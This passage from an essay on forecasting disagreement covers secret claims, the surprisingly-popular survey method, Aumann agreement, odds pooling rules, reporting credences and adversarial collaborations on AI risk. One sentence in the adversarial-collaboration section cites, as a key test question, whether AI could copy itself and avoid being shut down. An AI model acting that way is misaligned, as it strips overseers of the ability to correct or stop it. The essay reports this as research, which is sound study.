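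One recent claim had official confirmation and was backed by costly action, but its methods were withheld. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they would switch their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now as previously planned.

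Governments had spoken first. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the Americans (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The companies later said that the US announcement was about their findings.

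| What the public heard | Who vouched for it | What outsiders could not check |
|---|---|---|
| The discovery is new and valid | NCSC | The mathematics |
| It concerns algorithms now in use | US agencies, NCSC, the companies | Which algorithms |
| There is no immediate threat to the public | NCSC, the companies | What an attack would cost, and whether it needs a quantum computer |
| The companies made their findings separately | The companies | Whether they found the same weaknesses, and when |

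These sources are less independent than they look. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner, which had learned of it from the companies. Whitehouse's remarks, as Martin reports them, do not make clear whether British cryptographers had worked through the mathematics themselves or relied on their ally's assessment. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, also called the matter urgent, but Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes him as saying that this followed a briefing. They may all have been repeating the same original finding.

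The confirmation is still strong evidence that the discovery is real. The NCSC employs people who can judge such work, takes no credit for the finding and would look foolish if the details later proved it wrong. It does want organisations to switch quickly, and Whitehouse used the discovery to argue that its deadlines are not optional. That motive might lead an official to overstate a finding's importance, but it is unlikely to lead one to confirm an invalid finding.

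It is much less clear how serious the discovery is. Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer quoted on 3 December in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, listed three possibilities: a new attack on the mathematical problems behind current encryption, a cheaper quantum attack on them, or better error correction for quantum computers. No public evidence favoured any of the three. In a statement two days later, the companies said the weaknesses were in the mathematics of the cryptography, which seems to exclude the third possibility. But they did not say whether an attack would run on ordinary computers. Postlethwaite thought an efficient attack that did would be fairly serious, whereas a quantum attack is not possible until there is a large enough quantum computer.

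The companies' new deadline doesn't settle this either. They were going to switch anyway, so the only extra burden is hurrying, and they may be hurrying partly because they expect other laboratories to find more weaknesses. The NCSC also knew of the discovery but kept its own timetable, under which the most important systems should switch by the end of 2030. The companies also didn't predict that anyone will break current encryption in 2027, although a reader could easily mistake their deadline for a forecast.

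They could have posted a hash of their full findings plus a random string at little risk. Outsiders could eventually have used it to check whether they knew on 5 December what they implied they knew. This is still an easier case than most secret claims about AGI, because a competent reviewer who sees a valid attack can confirm it at once, while no reviewer can confirm today that AGI will arrive in 2036.

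### Asking people what others will answer

Some people can't disclose their evidence but could still answer an anonymous survey. However, if most respondents lacked that evidence, their answers would outweigh the informed ones in a vote or an average. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose also asking everyone what share of the others will give each answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

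Take the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city in that state. The capital is in fact Harrisburg, and those who know this also expect most others to get it wrong. For comparison, people also answer whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. These numbers come from a model in the paper, in which everyone reasons perfectly from what they know:

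| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who answer no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes share predicted by those who answer yes | 86% | 50% |
| Yes share predicted by those who answer no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

For Philadelphia, the average prediction is:

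⅔ × 86% + ⅓ × 71% ≈ 81%

Only 67% answer yes, so "no" is more popular than expected, and "no" is correct. For Columbia, "yes" is more popular than expected and is also correct. The votes and confidence are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only those could get both right.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Across 490 questions it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. At that rate, if a majority vote got 20 questions out of 100 wrong, the method would get about 16 wrong. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge.

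On the questions where people had stated their confidence, the method made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. It made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, but that difference could be due to chance. The paper reports 290 of these questions, although the three studies it lists as measuring confidence contain only 210.

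The results on art are the most suggestive for technology. Professionals know that most works are cheap, so each of them leans towards a low price for an unfamiliar one, and a vote counts this shared knowledge again for each person. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Forecasters may be just as reluctant to give an early date, since they all know that most predictions of imminent breakthroughs fail.

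All these questions already had answers when people responded. Rutchick and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tried the method on forecasts of football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. It did slightly better than other ways of combining predictions when the forecasters had shown expertise on an objective test. That advantage is much smaller than the one on state capitals, and these outcomes were very different from the arrival of a technology a decade away.

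The method also relies on people having a reasonable idea of what others think. If they just guess an even split, it gives the same answer as a majority vote, as the economist Aurelien Baillon points out in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*. People's guesses about others may also depend on whom they know. Suppose 25% of AI researchers expect AGI by 2030. In a survey of academics who rarely meet such people, the average prediction might be 10%, which would make "by 2030" surprisingly popular. If the respondents worked at AI companies and heard that date every day, they might predict 40%, which would make it surprisingly unpopular. The result would change without anyone having learned anything new about AGI. Respondents who want a particular answer to win can also predict a falsely low share for it, unless the survey rewards accurate predictions.

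An AI company could still learn something by asking its technical staff both questions about a milestone due within a year. If the minority's answer is surprisingly popular and later proves correct in several such rounds, outsiders would have some reason to think the minority knows something, even if its members never reveal what. The method may fail for AGI itself, because it can only bring out knowledge that someone in the group already has.

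## How far a confident forecaster should move toward less certain peers

The claimant at 60% now meets a peer who gives the same milestone a 30% chance. They agree on the wording and the deadline, and both would have said 10% before they looked into the question. Depending on why the peer says 30%, the claimant may have good reason to stay at 60%, fall to 45% or even rise to 85%.

How far the claimant should move depends on why the peer is less certain. The peer may not have seen some of the claimant's evidence. If the claimant has already allowed for everything the peer knows, the claimant has no reason to move and should show the peer the rest. The peer may have found different evidence that raised their estimate from 10% to 30%, and it should raise the claimant's estimate too. If both have studied the same evidence and the peer thought it weaker, the claimant has a reason to lower their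 estimate. If the peer has positive reasons to think that nobody can predict the date, the claimant may have to lower it further than the peer's own estimate suggests.

### Why two rational people can't agree to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the two numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The result holds even if they have different evidence.

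Two forecasters can know each other's estimates and still disagree. In an example adapted from Aumann's, someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Anna and Ben estimate the chance that it is the 1 or the 4. Anna learns only whether the card is in the lower pair (1 or 2) or the upper pair. Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Anna says one in two. Ben has ruled out only the 4, so he says one in three. They disagree even though each could have predicted the other's answer.

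Suppose Ben now announces his number. Anna learns nothing, because she already knew the card wasn't the 4. But if she had known only that it was in the upper pair, she would have realised that it was the 3 and dropped to 0%. When she stays at 50%, Ben can infer that the card isn't the 3, so he moves to 50% as well.

The proof assumes that both people reason correctly from true evidence and trust each other to do so. Aumann recognised that people who respect each other's opinions often still disagree, and suggested that they may suspect each other of systematic errors. He also showed that a probability alone may not show how much evidence is behind it. Suppose two people know nothing about a coin's bias, and each tosses it in private. Someone who sees one head in one toss should give the next toss a two-thirds chance of heads, and so should someone who sees three heads in four tosses.

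Rational people can reach agreement by exchanging revised numbers. Dawid and Mortera (2018), in *A Note on Prediction Markets*, illustrate this with two imaginary experts who forecast a car's price. One knows 11 of its features, the other knows nine, and both know how all the features relate to price. On their own, the first would forecast about $40,600 and the second about $30,600. After ten rounds of taking turns to announce revised forecasts, they settle on about $39,700, which is also the best forecast from all 20 features. Averaging their original forecasts would have given $35,600.

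People can agree without having combined what they know. In another of Dawid and Mortera's examples, two people each see the result of a different coin toss, and the question is whether the tosses match. Both say 50% however often they compare forecasts, but they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw. Forecasters should therefore exchange evidence whenever they can.

### When both have judged the same evidence

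Suppose the claimant and the peer have exchanged every document and argument, and the claimant still says 60% and the peer 30%. Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that they should give the two judgements equal weight. He defines a peer as someone who is as likely to be right as you are if the two of you disagree.

Elga imagines two friends who watch a long series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won. Suppose you were 70% confident of being right in each disagreement. After 100 of them, without learning any of the results, you would conclude that you were the better judge, having been right about 70 times to your friend's 30. That would be absurd, because you would have learned only that you disagreed.

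Under this view, your probability of being right should be the one you would have given before thinking the question through, if you had known the circumstances of the disagreement. That doesn't always mean splitting the difference. Elga borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen in which two friends divide a modest restaurant bill, and one calculates that each owes $28, the other $280. The first friend can reasonably favour $28, because anyone would have said beforehand that an absurd answer was probably the mistaken one. The claimant could likewise dismiss an absurd forecast, but a forecast of 30% isn't absurd.

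Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view. His most damaging objection is that it ignores what the original evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports only a 20% chance that a technology will arrive by a given date, but two careless forecasters say 60% and 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 70%, and that forecast would count as reasonable merely because they had compared their mistaken ones. On Kelly's "total evidence view", what people should believe depends on the original evidence as well as on what their peers think of it. Someone who judged the evidence well may be right to move less than halfway toward a peer.

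Kelly also doubts that any body of evidence supports exactly one credence. If 70% and a slightly lower figure are both reasonable, he sees no reason why two people who hold them should have to change. This seems right for forecasts of when a technology will arrive, where nobody can defend choosing 60% over 57%.

The claimant can't apply Kelly's view without already knowing who judged the evidence well, and each person thinks they did. Elga points out that even if you were the better judge of the races, comparing answers with your friend would give you no evidence of it.

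The equal weight view has other problems. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, observes that some of its defenders' own peers reject it, so the defenders should become less confident in it. Elga discusses the complaint that it would leave people without convictions on almost any hard question. That matters less for forecasters, who can act on a probability without a conviction. A claimant who falls from 60% to 45% still gives the milestone three times the consensus probability.

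Averaging their forecasts therefore seems the better default for technology forecasters who have judged the same evidence. But they should first look for the exact step where their reasoning diverges. If the peer has misread a chart, for example, the two are no longer equally likely to be right about this question, so the forecaster who claims to know better needn't weight both forecasts equally.

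### Three ways to combine two numbers

A *pooling rule* turns several people's credences into one. The simplest is the arithmetic mean. Another is the geometric mean of the odds, which for two people is the square root of their odds multiplied together. Multiplicative pooling leaves out the square root and uses the product itself. For 80% and 50%, the odds are 4 and 1:

Arithmetic mean: (80% + 50%) / 2 = 65%

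Geometric mean of odds: √(4 × 1) = 2, or about 67%

Multiplicative pooling: 4 × 1 = 4, or 80%

The arithmetic mean of the credences and the geometric mean of the odds usually give similar answers, but they differ widely when someone is nearly certain. For credences of 50% and 1%, the arithmetic mean is about 26%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9%. Both means always lie between the two credences.

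Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, think it is sometimes a mistake for a confident forecaster to move toward less certain peers. They quote Christensen's case of a doctor who is 97% confident of a drug dosage and asks an equally qualified colleague, who independently reaches the same dosage with 96% confidence. Averaging would make the doctor slightly less confident, even though a second expert has just confirmed the answer. Multiplicative pooling would raise the doctor's confidence to 99.9%.

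Multiplicative pooling also gives the same answer regardless of the order in which people meet. Suppose a forecaster at 30% meets peers at 50% and 80%, and moves to the simple average after each meeting. The forecaster ends at 60% if they meet the 50% peer first, but at 52.5% if they meet the 80% peer first. Multiplying the odds gives 63% in either order.

Multiplicative pooling uses a peer's odds as a likelihood ratio. Anyone who pools this way assumes that the peer would be four times as likely to say 80% (odds of 4 to 1) if the milestone is going to be met as if it isn't, and equally likely to say 50% in both cases. Hearing "50%" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a claimant at 80% stays at 80%.

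A confident forecaster can sensibly ignore a peer's estimate of 50% if the peer started at 50% and has learned nothing since. Ignoring it is wrong if the peer started at 10% and found evidence that raised their estimate to 50%, since that evidence multiplied their odds by 9. It is also wrong if the peer has studied all the confident forecaster's evidence and concluded that it supports only 50%.

### When the evidence is independent

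Suppose both people start from the same odds, o. The claimant then finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of L, and the peer finds separate evidence with a ratio of M:

Claimant's odds = o × L

Peer's odds = o × M

Someone who had all the evidence would apply both ratios to the starting odds:

Combined odds = o × L × M = (claimant's odds × peer's odds) / o

So they should multiply their odds and divide by the odds they both started from. Without the division, the starting odds would count twice. In the example, both started at 10%, or odds of 1/9. The claimant's 60% is odds of 3/2 and the peer's 30% is odds of 3/7:

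(3/2 × 3/7) / (1/9) ≈ 5.8, or about 85%

The claimant, at 60%, should become more confident after meeting a peer at 30%. Both started at 10%, so the peer's evidence multiplied the odds by about 3.9. The claimant hadn't yet counted that evidence, and doing so raises their estimate to 85%. The peer should also move to 85% after counting the claimant's evidence. If they had multiplied their current odds together without dividing by the starting odds, they would both have arrived at 39%, as though the peer had started at 50% and found evidence against the milestone.

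Easwaran and colleagues give this formula for people who share background knowledge. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, prove a more general version for people who started with different probabilities. The claimant should divide by the *peer's* starting odds, because this isolates what the peer has learned since. If the peer has moved from 20% to 30%, the claimant should rise from 60% to only 72%. If the peer has always said 30%, the claimant should stay at 60%.

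Sometimes the claimant can't find out what opinion the peer started with. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that multiplying the odds anyway amounts to combining both starting opinions and then adding all the evidence. The claimant may want this if the peer's starting opinion reflects good judgement, as with Hall's analyst-expert, but it is less attractive if the peer just guessed.

Independence here means that, once we know whether the milestone will be met, knowing one person's evidence doesn't help us predict the other's. This is a strong assumption. If ten peers had each gone from 10% to 30% on independent evidence, the claimant's odds should rise to more than a million to one. Such an extreme result is reason to suspect that the ten relied on the same sources.

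The answer also depends on how finely people divide up the possibilities, as Easwaran and colleagues warn. Suppose the milestone's deadline is the end of 2030, and the two people also give probabilities for later periods:

| | By 2030 | 2031–2045 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both started at | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Claimant now | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Peer now | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Combined | 79% | 18% | 2% |

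To get the last row, they multiply their probabilities for each period, divide by the starting probability, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. The chance by 2030 is now 79% instead of 85%, because they have taken into account that the peer's evidence also favours 2031–2045. Forecasters who disagree about a date should therefore compare their probabilities for several periods.

### When the peer thinks nobody can know the date

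Suppose the claimant went from 10% to 60% because of a steep trend in computing power. The peer hasn't examined that trend and still says 10%. But the peer has studied old forecasts and found that such trends were only twice as common when the technology arrived by the forecast date as when it didn't. If the claimant combines the two forecasts in the usual way, dividing by the starting odds, the peer's 10% makes no difference and the claimant stays at 60%.

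That would be a mistake, because the peer's finding affects how strongly the trend supports the claim. The claimant had given the trend a likelihood ratio of 13.5. If the right ratio is 2, the claimant's credence should fall to 18%. This figure can't be calculated from the two credences alone, so the claimant has to ask what the peer found and re-estimate the trend's strength as evidence.

A peer who says "nobody can know" when a technology will arrive may well have a point, since only 14% of the longer-range forecasts in Fye and colleagues' study came close to the right date. But that claim also needs evidence. If the peer has looked at neither past forecasts nor the claimant's argument, the claimant has little reason to move toward the peer's view.

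A forecaster who has no idea when a technology will arrive should spread their probability over many years, which often means giving a low figure for any early deadline. Thinking the date unpredictable isn't a reason to say 50%. Someone who gives a 50% chance by 2030 and also a 50% chance by 2040 implies that the technology has no chance of arriving in between.

### When the evidence partly overlaps

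Most forecasters of the same technology share some evidence and have some of their own. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, use an example to show why the overlap matters. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random and tosses it, and it lands heads. Anyone who sees this should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at two-thirds. If two people saw the same toss, their combined answer should still be two-thirds. If they saw different tosses of it, both heads, the combined answer should be four-fifths. Each person reports two-thirds in either case, so nobody can combine their answers correctly without knowing whether they saw the same toss.

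In their general model, the outcome depends on the sum of many small pieces of information, some for the event and some against, and each forecaster sees only some of them. When forecasters have seen nearly the same pieces, the best combined forecast is close to an average of their forecasts. As the overlap shrinks, the best combined forecast moves away from that average, often beyond any individual's forecast.

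Satopää and colleagues worked out the case where everyone starts at 50%, but the same calculation works for a start of 10%. For a claimant at 60% and a peer at 30% who have seen equal amounts, it gives:

| Share of each person's information that the other also has | Combined forecast if each has seen 10% of all the information | If each has seen 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 95% |
| A quarter | 73% | 79% |
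| Half | 61% | 64% |
| Three-quarters | 52% | 53% |
| Nearly all | 45% | 45% |

The top row is higher than the 85% above because the model treats the two people's information as unrelated before anyone knows the outcome, whereas the odds formula treats it as unrelated once the outcome is known. The rows for half and three-quarters depend much less on how much each person has seen. If about half the information overlaps, the claimant should keep roughly the same forecast.

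Two people who can say what their shared evidence would justify by itself can use a simpler method, with that figure as their common starting point. Suppose both have read a report that would justify 20%, and each has since found separate evidence. They should then multiply their odds together and divide by 1/4, the odds for 20%, which gives 72%.

*Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) tested a later version of the model on forecasts of political events and on students' guesses at strangers' weights from photographs. The model did better than standard methods that treat disagreement as random error around the truth. The students had all seen the same photographs, but they may have paid attention to different parts of them. Similarly, two forecasters who have read the same papers may have relied on different parts, so they can appear to disagree about the same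 evidence when the evidence they used only partly overlaps.

Still, these results don't justify going far beyond the average for technology dates. Satopää and colleagues expect the best forecast to stay closer to an average when forecasters share sources and the problem is hard. Both conditions usually hold when people predict a technology years ahead.

### Choosing a rule

Before combining anything, the claimant should ask the peer three questions.

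- What have you seen? Each person lists the facts and arguments that moved them most, then they mark the ones they have in common.
- Where did you start? Few people remember, so it may help to ask what they would say about a similar technology they had never studied.
- What would change your mind? If the peer names a result that the claimant has already seen, the peer lacked evidence, and the claimant can supply it. If the peer has seen that result too and thinks it weak, they have judged the same evidence differently. If no result would change the peer's mind, the claimant should ask whether the peer has grounds for thinking the date unpredictable or just isn't responding to evidence.

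The answers suggest which rule to use. The last column assumes that the claimant and the peer both started at 10%, and that the claimant is now at 60% and the peer at 30%. The exception is the last row, where the peer is still at 10%.

| What the claimant finds | What to do | Claimant's new credence |
|---|---|---|
| The peer lacks some of the claimant's evidence and has nothing to add | Stay, and share the evidence | 60% |
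| Their evidence is independent | Multiply the odds and divide by the odds they started from | 85% |
| About half their evidence overlaps | Estimate what the shared part justifies and divide by those odds, or use the partial information model | A little over 60% |
| They have judged the same evidence and are equally reliable | Average | 45% |
| The peer has good grounds for doubting the claimant's main evidence | Estimate that evidence's strength again | 18% with the trend above |

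If the peer changes their number after seeing the claimant's evidence, the claimant should start again from the new number. A peer who goes from 30% to 60% has accepted that evidence, so multiplying by their new odds would count it twice.

The claimant often won't be sure which row applies. Someone who thinks independent evidence and complete overlap are equally likely could choose about 65%, halfway between 85% and 45%. But claimants have a motive to call the evidence independent, because then even a doubtful peer makes them more confident, so it is safer to let the peer mark the overlaps first.

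## How a confident forecaster should deal with less certain peers

Suppose the claimant has moved from 60% to 45% to allow for the peer's opinion. Each still thinks the other has misjudged the evidence. They must decide what to tell other people, how to go on arguing, and what to do about the milestone in the meantime.

### Reporting two numbers

If a journalist asks how likely the milestone is, the claimant can honestly give either their own impression, 60%, or their all-things-considered credence, 45%. The lower figure is the better guide for the claimant's own decisions. But it already takes the peer's opinion into account, so anyone who hears it and then hears from the peer will count that opinion twice.

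Lewis recommends that forecasters report the estimate they held before adjusting for their peers' views, so that nobody's opinion is counted twice. In his example, Charlie ended up at 60% instead of 53% because Beatrice had already averaged her estimate with Adam's, which Charlie couldn't tell from the numbers alone.

The damage is worse in a large group. Suppose 100 forecasters announce a date one after another, each giving 80% weight to the average so far and 20% to their own impression. If their impressions err independently, the typical error in the final average will be about 44% of the typical error in one person's impression. If they had all announced their own impressions, it would be 10%. The average from the hundred who deferred is about as accurate as the average from five who didn't, even though most of the hundred made their own figures more accurate by deferring.

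A claimant's own impression of when a technology will arrive can allow for the poor record of past forecasts, or for the chance that the claimant's model is wrong. It leaves out only what other people think about the question.

The drawback of giving two numbers is that most listeners want one to act on. A journalist who hears "60% on my own reading, 45% after listening to others" may print only the 60%. Two numbers also let a claimant cheat by citing the 60% if the milestone arrives and the 45% if it doesn't, so the claimant should say in advance which one to score. The 60% is a better test of the claimant's judgement, because the 45% partly reflects other people's.

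### Saying whose forecast it is

Many people who can name a date for AGI have never worked one out. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people in the field were treating each other's dates as independent when all their knowledge came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". This would make them too sure of their dates, and would lead people who talked to each other a lot to converge for no good reason. Clarke wants people to say how they reached their date, even if the answer is unimpressive. The suggested replies include that they put their own numbers into someone else's model after half an hour's thought, or that they have no view and don't know whom to trust.

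For *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) asked readers of two online forums whom they deferred to. The 91 who replied most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Several others they often named based their views on assumptions similar to Cotra's. Cotra's 2020 forecast greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Ten people who adopted its date would have looked like ten forecasters who agreed, but they would all have adopted the same mistake.

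The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical even of those forums. Some may also have named themselves because people admire independent thinking. Clarke concedes that the line between deferring and having an independent impression is vague, since nobody has settled how much of an argument a person must check before the conclusion counts as their own. A forecaster who has heard "2040" all year may sincerely believe they reached that date independently.

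But even a rough answer helps. If the peer says "30%, mostly because I trust Cotra", the claimant knows to read Cotra and not to count the peer as a second opinion. The peer's trust is still slight evidence that Cotra is reliable.

### Answering the peer's reasons first

Yudkowsky urges people to show that an idea is wrong before they explain why others believe it. A confident forecaster who has failed to persuade someone will be tempted to skip to explaining why that person disagrees. Even someone refuting the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, Yudkowsky says, should first explain how we know it doesn't.

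He then gives a psychological explanation for his opponents' views. He thinks some people favor modesty because they are too afraid of trying something and failing, and that others hear a claim to know better as a claim to higher rank than the speaker deserves, and want to put the speaker down. He follows his own rule, because he spends several chapters on the arguments first. But a reader who remembers only the explanation can use it to dismiss any cautious critic, and the critic can reply that people who announce predictions early are after status too.

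Even if a peer doubts a forecast out of envy, that gives the forecaster no new reason to believe it, and the peer's arguments may still be good.

Motives matter more when someone's reasons can't be assessed. Taylor could reasonably ask who gained from a secret argument for early AGI, because there was nothing else to examine. Goldman's layperson has to consider interests when the arguments are too technical to follow. But a peer who has explained their 30% deserves a reply to the explanation.

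In debates about AI, doubtful peers usually give arguments that a confident forecaster can reply to. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which used language models to analyse the arguments on each side, found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differ mainly over causes and forecasts. One side sees AI as an artefact whose makers can anticipate and control it, and the other sees it as a process whose abilities and failures people can't foresee. Because the study examined written arguments, it doesn't show that motives are unimportant. But a confident forecaster can use its findings to ask a doubtful peer how far people can foresee and control what AI does.

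### Aschenbrenner's "few hundred people"

To many readers, the opening of *Situational Awareness* seems to break this rule. Aschenbrenner writes that the world will soon "wake up", and that for now perhaps a few hundred people can see what is coming. One critic, who saw no evidence that AGI was near, objected that this divides people into an enlightened few and a sleeping mass. Anyone who disagrees then appears to lack awareness and so needs no answer. The critic added that conspiracy theorists explain their lack of support the same way, but did not accuse Aschenbrenner of bad intentions.

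In Aschenbrenner's defence, an early minority may be right, and a small group that understood something important before everyone else would have to describe itself in roughly these words. Several of his technical forecasts have since come true, and he admits that his circle may turn out to be "an odd footnote in history". Most of the series also consists of arguments that a sceptic can check, which few conspiracy theories offer.

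The defence shows that people who use this framing can be right, but small groups that are wrong describe themselves in the same way, so a reader learns almost nothing from it. The framing also dismisses doubtful experts as asleep, when one of them might have found an error in the trend lines. Aschenbrenner could have said that most AI researchers had seen the same trends and expected slower progress, and then explained where he thought they went wrong.

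### What months of debate changed

People may still disagree after courteously answering each other's reasons. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offered money for persuading others. The median domain expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

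From Aumann's theorem, we would expect ideally rational people to change their forecasts much more. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. People who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried others were.

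Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and having forgotten the question by the time it came. Another had wanted calls instead of comment threads.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group, and added video calls. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes eight weeks of work by 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

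| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100: at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

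Much of the small change in estimates came from events outside the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. Their disagreement wasn't mainly about the next few years either. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

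Some questions affected one person's forecast more than they affected the gap between the two groups. For example, a sceptic whose estimate is 1% might think a question has a 20% chance of resolving "yes". A "yes" would raise their estimate to 3.4%, and a "no" would lower it to 0.4%. At least half of each group had a question that was roughly this informative or more so. But the questions that mattered most to the sceptics were seldom the ones that mattered most to the concerned group.

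The deepest differences were about how to reason. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals once humans arrived. A confident forecaster who keeps showing a sceptical peer new benchmark results may not be addressing the reasons for that peer's doubt.

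This was a small project, and its organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how often debate fails in general. Results in other fields look somewhat better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2026) reports on a survey and interviews of 29 scholars who had completed joint projects with their opponents. About 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. But these scholars could usually run an experiment together, and the survey left out anyone who had given up halfway.

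A confident forecaster should argue with a peer to find out exactly where they differ, but shouldn't expect to change the peer's mind. If the peer still says 30% after 80 hours of argument, that doesn't show that either of them is stubborn.

### When a low probability is enough

A well-known quarrel of this kind took place in New York early in 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, had just heard that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. He thought this might release more neutrons, which could split further atoms in a chain reaction and make a bomb possible. He asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to urge Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the matter secret. Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Rabi passed on the request.

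When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and that by "remote" he meant about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

Szilard told the story on tape about twenty years later, so the wording may not be exact. He thought both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant taking precautions in case it was real.

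Rabi had seen that they didn't need to agree on the probability. If p is the chance of the event, L is the loss that preparation would prevent and C is what the preparation costs, it is worth preparing when:

p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose preparing for the milestone costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of damage. Anyone who gives the milestone more than a 5% chance should prepare, including the claimant (now at 45%), the peer (30%) and anyone who accepts the consensus (15%). If preparing costs $8 million, the threshold is 40% and only the claimant would pay. Working out the threshold before arguing is worthwhile because everyone is often on the same side of it.

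Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics reasoned this way. One called a 1% risk high, and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance. A contributor to *broad timelines* makes a similar case about dates. This contributor gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and would concentrate on early dates partly because a world that still resembles today's is easier to plan for, and partly because an early arrival would be more dangerous.

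This reasoning is easy to abuse, since a forecaster can justify almost anything by describing a large enough disaster. L should include only the damage that the preparation would prevent, and C should include what people lose if the technology comes late. For example, someone who leaves university because AGI might arrive in three years may work for decades without a degree if it takes thirty.

The quality of the evidence behind a peer's estimate matters too. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, advises policymakers to ask how strong the evidence is both for and against a risk occurring. Two peers may both say 30%, one after weighing strong evidence on both sides and the other for lack of any evidence. In the second case, it may be better to fund research before precautions.

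Szilard did this himself. He borrowed $2,000 from an inventor, rented a gram of radium, and detected the neutrons in an afternoon with his colleague Walter Zinn. Fermi borrowed the same neutron source and found them with a different experiment. Szilard and Fermi had settled part of their disagreement within weeks, and Szilard hadn't needed anyone to agree with him first.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* retells the exchange on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of AI. People remember it because Szilard was right, and they rarely retell warnings that came to nothing. From 1933 he had mainly hoped to use beryllium, partly because physicists had published a wrong mass for helium. British colleagues thought his scheme unworkable, and Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, notes that they were correct about the mechanisms he was then considering. In December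 1938 Szilard gave up and asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent, shortly before he heard about uranium fission.

### Why urgency doesn't settle the matter

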